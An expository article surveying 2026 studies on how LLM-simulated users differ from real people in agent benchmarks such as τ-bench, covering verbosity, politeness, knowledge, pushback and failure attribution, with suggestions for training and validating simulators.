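*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers across all 165 tasks in τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles customers' orders or flight bookings, and a program checks the resulting database. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most general-purpose models as customers, it succeeded more often, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

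One reason is that simulated customers leave the agent less to ask about. In an example from the study, a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and order date in a single message, while a person would typically give only a first name and say they need help with a return. Simulated customers are also more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

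In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), one of the 21 people who rehearsed interviews with simulated participants said they hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions because the replies "covered everything", while in real interviews the answers come out "bit by bit". Agents tested with such simulated users get little practice in noticing that an answer is incomplete.

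*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in 909 conversations between 107 people and AI assistants. In maths tutoring, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, while those of a simulator that reasoned before replying averaged 89.5. Giving the simulator a profile of each user cut its average to 23.5 words. It also raised the correlation between people's ratings of the assistants and ratings based on simulated conversations, from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. However, each profile was derived from that person's real conversation, so the method requires recording people's conversations first.

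Simulated users don't always make an agent look better than real users do. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, had failed all five attempts at each of the hardest tasks with simulated users, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded in only 39% of attempts with the Americans. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers chose the tasks by their simulated results and had only three at each level. An agent that fails five times in a row has probably been unlucky, and will tend to do better on another attempt whether the user is simulated or real.

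Seshadri and colleagues also examined why 45 conversations with simulated users and 45 with people failed. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's tool calls, when real users more often need the agent to notice that they have misunderstood something or left out part of the task.

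Some simulated users also know more than real users would. In a test on science news from *KnowledgeGain* (2026), people answered "I don't know" to 24.1% of questions and got 35.2% right. A language model answering directly got 91.6% right and never said it didn't know. The test wasn't about clarification, but a simulated user that answered this way would make almost any question look answerable. Telling the model to ignore what it knows may not be enough. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked simulated people to rate real items and invented twins with similar descriptions. Even when instructed to know nothing about the items, the simulated people rated well-regarded real ones differently from their twins.

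Knowledge can also change how a simulated user responds to disagreement. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or supported a user's belief, and had models write the user's next message. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after support. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two Claude simulators responded to disagreement much as people did, though they pushed back more often overall.

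If an agent wrongly suggested that Paris uses calendar quarters, a simulated user like the one based on Luna would probably correct it, but a real user who wasn't sure might not.

Better prompts don't reliably solve these problems. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator resembled people on a 100-point scale. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. When they rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

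Training a simulator may work better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model both for conveying the user's whole request and for writing messages that a detector mistook for a person's. The model met both standards in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Ask2Decide includes human sessions with only one agent, so nobody can yet check the ranking of its four models this way.
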